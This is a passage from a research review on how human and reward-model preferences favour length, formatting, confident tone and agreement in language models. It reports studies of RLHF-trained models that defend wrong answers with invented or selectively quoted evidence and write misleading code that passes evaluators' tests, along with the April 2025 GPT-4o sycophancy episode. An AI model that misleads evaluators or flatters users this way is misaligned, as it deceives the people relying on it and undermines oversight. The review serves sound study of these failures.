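Twenty-five technology professionals and researchers who knew language models well also judged these comparisons. Five of them rated each comparison, and their agreement was fairly high. The table shows how often they preferred the tested model's answer to GPT-4's, first with the fixed reference and then with the length-matched one. The "quality enhancement" instruction asked for an answer that was detailed, relevant and logical.

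| Instruction to the tested model | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Qwen1.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% → 29.6% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% → 56.0% | 46.1% → 42.0% | 45.5% → 40.0% |
| Quality enhancement | 66.7% → 58.9% | 53.5% → 51.6% | 46.6% → 43.2% |

The GPT-4 column is the easiest to interpret because the same model wrote both answers. Matching the answers on length moved every figure about halfway to 50%, so much of the advantage of detailed answers, and of the penalty for concise ones, depended on the difference in length.

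The remaining half is harder to explain. If the instruction to be concise had changed only the amount of information, and matching had equalised it, concise answers should have won about half the time. One reason they didn't may be that the bands are wide, since GPT-4's concise answers averaged 112 words and references in the lowest band averaged 146. The instruction may also have removed something raters valued that word counts don't measure. The two comparisons also differed in more than length, because GPT-4 wrote the new references to a word limit, which could have made them better or worse.

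Matching hardly helped the concise answers from Llama and Qwen. They still lost heavily to short answers from GPT-4, so most of their penalty cannot come from competing with a longer reference.

Another method corrects for length after the judging. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model to an automatic judge's choices and uses it to predict what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. This correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The human votes were not corrected for length, so the improvement suggests that the judge favored long answers more than the voters did.

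Hu and colleagues reject this method because its results differ widely from human choices. It gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 35%, while people preferred them only 11% of the time. But the 11% still includes the effect of length, which the method is meant to remove, so the length-matched human figure of 30% is a fairer comparison. The criticism is stronger for the other two models. The method gave their concise answers 26% and 31%, against length-matched human figures of 7% and 9%.

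Matching also gives a rough estimate of how much preference training improves a model beyond making it wordier. With GPT-4 judging, most of the improvement from direct preference optimization remained at every model size when the references were matched. The largest TÜLU 2 model's win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points against the fixed references and by 7.0 against matched ones. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

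So a preference for length is partly sensible, but training on it is still risky. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a genuine human preference for a format can cause problems, because a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content. A model can also make an answer longer more easily than it can make it better.

### Lists, headings, bold type and emojis

Well-formatted answers are often long, so a simple count of which answers people chose can mistake one preference for the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, separates them with a method called style control. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the formula that ranks the models:

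$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ contains the style differences, and $\gamma$ contains the weight of each difference. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers before normalising it, so twenty extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. A weight in $\gamma$ resembles the selection gradient, which is the effect of one trait on the chance of acceptance with other measured traits held constant.

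LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) repeated the analysis with emojis and emotional tone added. All the weights in the table come from human votes.

| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, formatting and length | 2025, with tone and emojis added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
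| Emojis | not included | not included | −0.004 |

Controlling for length removed about 70% of the apparent preference for lists, two-thirds of the preference for bold type and nearly half of the preference for headings. Controlling for formatting had little effect on the weight for length, which fell from 0.267 to 0.249. If the style differences are in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between equally strong models. An answer one standard deviation higher in its use of lists would win about 51% of the time.

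These effects were small, but controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to length. The regression also corrects only for influences that someone has thought to include. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced corrections for two more. In comparisons that began partway through a chat, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies also had an advantage.

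Scale AI's users also liked richer formatting. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone. It fell back to ninth when Scale AI also controlled for length and loading time.

The preference also depends on the request. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how tastes vary with the prompt. Bold type, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Tastes for verbosity also varied, as expected when some users ask for a concise script and others for a detailed travel plan. An average weight near zero could therefore hide the fact that lists make acceptance more likely for some prompts and less likely for others.

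Model judges cannot replace people in this research because their preferences differ from people's. Zhang and colleagues found that both Arena voters and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with bold type, lists and exclamation marks, but only GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links. LMArena's slightly negative weight for emojis is consistent with the finding about voters, although the tone categories in that analysis may have absorbed some of the emojis' appeal. When two answers differed only in emojis, GPT-4 chose the one with them 87% of the time. In September 2026, Arena reported that newer AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them.

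Most of this human evidence comes from two platforms, and much of it from English speakers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's comparison site, which could broaden the evidence. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. Termignon and colleagues list length, emojis and a conversational style among the likely influences on votes, but they do not estimate the effects. Other researchers can estimate them because the votes and answers are public, but they cannot compare voters by age, education or occupation, which the site does not record.

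### How little formatting bias a reward model needs

A weak preference among people can still become a strong one in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 answer pairs, none of which contained bold type or lists. When two answers were otherwise the same, the model chose the one with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14% of the data) in which only the preferred answer contained a list raised that figure to 71.5%. Adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%, and a similar number of bold-type pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

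*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a stronger effect from a similar mixture. With 0.7% of pairs favouring bold type and 1.4% favouring lists, an ordinary reward model chose bold versions 89% of the time and lists 92.5%.

The added pairs were artificial and perfectly consistent, and they differed only in format. Human choices are noisier, so a few hundred of them would probably have less effect. But the experiments show that the size of a preference among raters poorly predicts its size in the reward model.

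Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train a version of Llama 3 that already used lists and bold type often. Training increased both, even with the reward model that had been trained without examples of either. Removing those examples had not made that reward model neutral about bold type, and the language model already used bold type often enough for training to reinforce it.

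## Do people accept a confident tone when they cannot check the answer?

Raters can see an answer's length, layout and tone at a glance, but usually not whether it is correct. People rate assertive answers higher than cautious ones, and in one experiment crowd workers also missed more of the factual errors in the assertive answers. Most of the evidence suggests that people dislike hedging rather than prefer emphatic certainty, so plainly worded answers are rated at least as highly as emphatic ones.

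### Why raters take shortcuts

Checking a factual claim can take many minutes, while noticing its tone takes a second. Suppose half of the candidate answers sound confident, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the hedged ones. A rater who accepts every confident answer and rejects every hedged one makes the right decision 60% of the time without checking anything. A rater paid per answer has little reason to do more. Even though tone does predict correctness here, this shortcut raises the share of correct answers only from 50% among the candidates to 60% among those accepted, while the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 100%.

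These invented numbers are close to real ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report asking nine models multiple-choice questions in 2023, mostly with instructions to express how sure they were or to explain their reasoning. Answers that expressed certainty were correct more often than those that expressed doubt (53% versus 32%), but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

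In an early case of a shortcut shaping a model, the model learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four summaries in 60,000 comparisons, and the model trained on a reward learned from their choices. It became what OpenAI calls a smart copier, which skipped greetings and other empty openings but otherwise copied whole sentences. In its news summaries, 2.5% of the sentences were new, compared with 91.7% before this training and 96.7% in the human-written reference summaries.

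OpenAI had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before training. But the labellers strongly preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones that the researchers found were also accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They even preferred a baseline that always copied the first three sentences. OpenAI suspected that the labellers wanted to work quickly, so they simply selected summaries that copied. It inferred this from their choices, as nobody watched them decide. If OpenAI is right, this shortcut made the summaries more accurate but lowered their quality.

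*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation rather than reporting settled opinions, especially when the question concerns values. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that such judgements can be unstable, but not that raters were responding to tone.

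### How tone changes the errors that raters find

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what influences people's overall ratings of a text. Crowd workers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. Other workers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered them much less.

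Workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). The researchers attribute the difference to the effort of checking facts. The lower agreement may also partly explain the low weight on factual errors, because inconsistent error labels cannot predict ratings well even if raters care about errors.

To test tone, Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the model's prompt and did not show them to the workers. In one version, they told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. In another, they told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Two more versions varied complexity, with either technical terms and long words or language suited to a child. The experiment covered 1,500 answers. Separate groups of workers rated quality, marked errors and judged how assertive and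 complex each answer was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 examples for each error type. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so they left refusals out of the main comparison.

The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. This gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. If these workers had filtered the answers, they would have been harsher on the cautious ones, even though those were more accurate.

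Unlike an authoritative manner, complex language did not lead workers to trust answers more than they should have in this experiment. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but the error rates workers reported barely changed with complexity.

These results support one of the three earlier explanations for a link between tone and acceptance, that a confident tone hides faults. Workers asked only to mark errors, not to say what they liked, still missed more errors when the answer was assertive. The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers estimated the true error rate themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The instructions also changed more than the answers' tone, since the cautious answers were shorter.

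Across all the answers, rated quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Under the straight-line approximation used earlier, picking the highest-rated of four candidates would raise assertiveness by 0.7 standard deviations. The correlation is probably lower for an ordinary generator, because the instructions deliberately varied the answers from timid to commanding. The correlation also doesn't establish that assertiveness raises ratings, since people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

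Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training passes this on to models. They compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences, with Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without this kind of reinforcement learning. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. At the same rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. The models also differ in size, training data and developer, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The way a developer uses human judgements may affect how assertive the model becomes. Command's less assertive answers also suggest that quality can improve without an equal rise in assertiveness.

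### Raters penalise doubt more than they reward certainty

Hosking and colleagues compared authoritative answers with timid ones, but most answers are neither. Zhou and colleagues distinguished plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") from those with a marker of certainty ("I'm certain it's...") or doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's..."). They showed 25 people in the United States difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a model's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The researchers also counted the markers in four preference datasets and scored the phrases with a reward model trained on those datasets.

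| Phrasing | How often people relied on the reply | Average reward-model score | Share of chosen answers with the marker | Share of rejected answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | nearly 90% | 4.03 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Certainty | nearly 90% | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Doubt | about 10% | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

People read a plain statement as confident. In the preference data, markers of doubt were more common among the rejected answers. Markers of certainty were too, but only slightly, so the raters did not favor emphasis. A model can therefore do better under these preferences by hedging less, without adding expressions of certainty.

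The preference against doubt in the data is small. Keeping only the chosen answers would lower the share with a marker of doubt from about 4.7% to 4.5%. Some of that drop may not come from people, since the title of one of the four datasets describes it as synthetic. The reward model's penalty for doubt appears much larger, which is consistent with how reward models exaggerate preferences for length and formatting. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the model on opening phrases alone, and it may score complete answers differently.

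They also compared three generations of GPT-3. The base model used more markers of doubt than of certainty. So did text-davinci-002, the FeedME model, which OpenAI trained partly on answers that people had accepted, so the filter had not made certainty more common than doubt. The order reversed in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Evidence about models trained on accepted answers is rare, but this comparison covers only one family of models, and the candidate answers behind text-davinci-002 came from a mixture of sources.

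People can learn how far to trust a model's expressions of certainty and doubt if someone tells them when they are wrong. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants got feedback after each of 50 questions, and the model expressed certainty only when it was right. After about 20 questions, they relied on nearly all the certain answers and almost none of the doubtful ones. A separate group saw five confident mistakes among the first 20 questions and still made the right choice only 86% of the time after the expressions of certainty had become reliable. Raters who filter training data may never find out whether an answer they accepted was correct, so they have less chance to learn when to trust a confident tone.

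Newer reward models still penalise expressions of uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored a direct wrong answer above a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A developer who uses such a model as a filter would discard many correct, suitably cautious answers.

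*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (September 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to accept an AI partner's contributions. When the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and none of the correct ones, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. In another condition, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of them fell on real mistakes. There, hedging lowered acceptance of wrong contributions from 57% to 41%, and of correct ones from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged mistakes rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The differences in this second condition were not statistically significant overall, so they are only suggestive.

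Accurate hedges therefore help people reject errors, but rejecting a wrong answer also removes its hedge from the training data. Raters may reject some correct answers because they are hedged, discarding good examples of caution. As a result, the accepted set contains few examples of a model saying that it is unsure.

### Answers trained to convince

A confident tone is only one way to get a wrong answer past a rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn other ways through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judged, under time limits, answers that small models gave before and after this training.

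In the reading task, QuALITY, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide whether the model was right. All were native English speakers experienced in reading and question-answering. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people roughly 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, APPS, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

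Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with either a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments or one that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Approval in the table is how often the evaluators judged an answer correct. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

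| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted (the false-positive rate) rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and by 18.3 on APPS. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, so a drop in effort is unlikely to explain the increase. The trained reading model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence and with more consistent arguments. The trained programming model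 wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. During training on the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story. So the language model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model, which could not have recognised it, could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. In the programming task, the code also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

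The three researchers then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 cannot process texts of that length. They also had the language model reason before answering. The result reversed, with accuracy rising to about 70%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

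In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but again withheld the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text. But unlike in the original run, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original fall, which was small (1.8 percentage points), and the older model or the old prompts must have contributed. The researchers ran no new human study and did not re-examine the other two set-ups. They accept the general claim that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this evidence shows.

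The original researchers replied that the reward model's flaws were deliberate. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters in a hurry, who cannot check a long reference text. They also said that popular training software often truncates text, but agreed that the largest companies may have enough computing power to avoid this. They still call the behaviour unintended because they did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception.

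The dispute does not undermine the human measurements, which showed that people who had the passage but too little time to read it accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. The case that ordinary training produces such answers is much weaker, because the one repaired set-up produced a more accurate model. The reply partly applies to human filters, because a rater who never opens the source is in much the same position as that reward model. But the model generating answers for that rater would normally have the source, so it could give correct answers for the rater to accept, which the original reading model usually could not do.

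### When a filter selects for confidence

Most of the evidence about how better-informed raters behave concerns citations. Like a confident tone, citations make an answer look credible and take time to check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on answers by models that search the web. Answers with more citations did better. In a sample of 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same weight in voters' choices (0.285 and 0.273).

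Experts voted differently from the public. In *SciArena* (2025), 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, compared answers about scientific literature after an hour of training. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradictory ones had a weight of −0.154. The number of citations had a weight of only 0.039, compared with 0.209 among the public. Hou, Daumé and colleagues later analysed 12,249 of the researchers' votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). They found that, with other features held constant, including the variety of sources, additional citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning, while more varied sources slightly raised it.

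The two groups differed in knowledge, training and the questions they asked, so the contrast does not show which of these mattered. Access to the sources may not be enough, since Search Arena voters could also look up the web pages cited. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, but they chose whether to check, so some may have done so because they were already suspicious.

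Having enough time also helps people judge what they read. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that participants with enough time were better at judging the relevance and trustworthiness of material. Among them, however, those who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. A developer who gives raters more time may therefore lose some of the benefit by also giving them an AI assistant.

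Some audiences also dislike firm answers, at least on contested subjects. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, were 8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral, whereas Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by the same margin. Much of the difference may come from the questions, since readers can reasonably want a firm answer about fixing a boiler and a balanced one about abortion.

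None of these experiments varied a rater's knowledge, time and access to sources separately while also varying tone. Together, they suggest that raters select for confidence most strongly when they judge specialist factual answers quickly, without knowing the subject or opening a source. This effect should be weaker when experts read the sources, and it can reverse when the answer is an opinion on a disputed question. A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty therefore has most reason to worry about hurried judgements of difficult factual answers, where the model is also more likely to be wrong.

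## Do users' own ratings select for agreement and flattery?

Users tend to rate an answer higher when it takes their side, so training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable. The clearest finding is that people rate an assistant lower when it challenges them. It is less certain that they reward flattery beyond what chatbots already offer, and one recent experiment found no sign that they do.

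### Why it matters who asked the question

Users who tap a thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, whereas paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions, usually under written guidelines. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour an agreeing answer because they find it more supportive of the person who asked, or because they hold the same mistaken belief and take the answer to be correct. A user who states a belief usually holds it, while an independent annotator may not.

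Suppose one person in five believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Suppose also that, when choosing between an answer that agrees with this belief and one that corrects it, believers pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. Annotators drawn at random would then pick the agreeing answer 40% of the time, so their choices would favour correction. But users who asked because they held the belief would pick it 80% of the time.

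Shapira and colleagues call labelling "author-coupled" when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling, but they have not tested this. Chatbot Arena's votes are author-coupled because visitors vote on answers to their own prompts.

Users know things that annotators have to guess, such as what they wanted and whether the answer helped. But few users leave ratings, and those who do are often responding to particular kinds of conversation. In the Meta chatbot data used in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, about 0.1% of messages received a heart. Hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and chats where users were bonding with the AI, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

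Meta trained versions of Llama 3 on a reward for hearts from users, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A lighter weight brought 9.7% more hearts and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. The answers became more cheerful without becoming longer. Under the heavier weight, the share containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% because the model had learned to associate hearts with farewells. The reward model for hearts also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely react warmly to being turned down. Meta measured tone, not agreement, but the experiment shows that training on users' reactions can move a model away from what annotators value.

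### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

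OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of how this may have happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

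Changes that look harmless separately could do this together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the combined reward scores answers that correct the user 0.4 points higher than answers that agree, and each of three changes shifts this gap 0.15 points towards agreement. With any one change, correction still scores 0.25 points higher, so testing that change alone would show no rise in sycophancy. With all three, agreement scores 0.05 points higher, and training starts to reinforce it.

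The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user tests, and later called this the wrong decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, says that the winning version did well because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had specifically objected that it was too sycophantic.

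The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied on much the same judgements as the new training signal. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, training on those ratings can make the model more agreeable, and the same preference can then help it pass the test.

It is unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offers only an "early assessment" that each change may have played a part. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated its effect. The accounts also differ slightly on what was new, since the first describes thumbs feedback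 as already in use for shaping OpenAI's models. The case is therefore strong evidence that favourable user ratings can accompany a serious rise in sycophancy, but weaker evidence that training on those ratings caused it.

### How labeller bias becomes a reward for agreement

The analysis by Shapira and colleagues explains how a preference among raters could produce such an effect through a reward model. Take a prompt $x$ in which the user states a mistaken belief. The generator can write an agreeing answer $y_1$ or a correcting answer $y_0$. Let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues define labeller bias as the average log-odds of that choice, over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer:

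$$B(x) = E\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

The bias is zero if raters are indifferent between the answers in every pair, and positive if they favour agreement in average log-odds. In the usual reward model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are the difference between their rewards, so the bias equals the reward gap, meaning the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every pair, the gap is about 0.41. If the gap is positive, mild optimisation makes agreement more common, by the covariance result described earlier.

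Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still receive less reward on average. Suppose 90% of them each have a 60% chance of being chosen by raters, while the other 10% are so fawning that their chance is only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the bias is −0.09 because the log-odds scale gives heavy losses a large weight.

Real choices may also not fit the reward model's formula. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove a lower bound:

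$$\text{reward gap} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting $P$, and both the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the average error is 2 percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. Raters would exceed that threshold if they chose the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every pair.

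This bias favours whatever the user believes, so raters can reward agreement both with a user who supports a policy and with one who opposes it. Balancing the opinions in the prompts would not remove this bias.

To measure how often the gap appears, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's opinion to factual questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons (DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B) then scored the answers.

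Agreeing answers had a higher average reward than correcting answers on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The gap also predicted how selection would change sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$n$ to answers from a different model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. As $n$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and less so on the others. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model was more sycophantic than before across the full set of prompts.

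Shapira and colleagues used the same reward model to measure the gap and to pick the winners, so this result supports the account of how selection works but is only indirect evidence about people's preferences. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the gap could partly reflect a preference for an encouraging or assertive tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. They derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the gap, but have not trained a model with it.

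### Do people prefer an assistant that takes their side?

Experiments with people can separate agreement from tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions.

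Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they trusted the affirming chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. One of the imagined-dispute experiments varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to rated quality, so the higher ratings did not depend on the reply sounding friendly.

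The responses that users approved of harmed the other person in the relationship, who had no say in the rating. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) address this problem by having a model simulate the views of the other people involved.

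These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so the difference in ratings could come from people disliking criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) added a neutral option. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had short conversations about it with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. If a developer kept only the chosen conversations, the sycophantic share would rise from 33.3% of the candidates to 54.6% of the accepted set, a selection differential of about 21 percentage points.

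People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. In a separate three-week study, participants assigned to a sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than participants assigned to a neutral one did. They also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), an effect that a rating collected at the end of a conversation would miss.

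Making an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic may not improve its ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used instructions to create several versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of them. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The table shows how much higher participants rated the other versions than the objective one on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment. It also shows each version's accuracy in a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions.

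| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | reference | reference |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants clearly preferred the ordinary version to the objective one, but neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, which already matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in benchmark tests. A filter based on such ratings might therefore remove disagreement from the training data without adding much flattery. With only about 50 people per version, though, the experiment could have missed a modest preference for the sycophantic versions. The instructions also changed the assistant's manner, so participants may have disliked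 the objective version's manner more than its disagreement.

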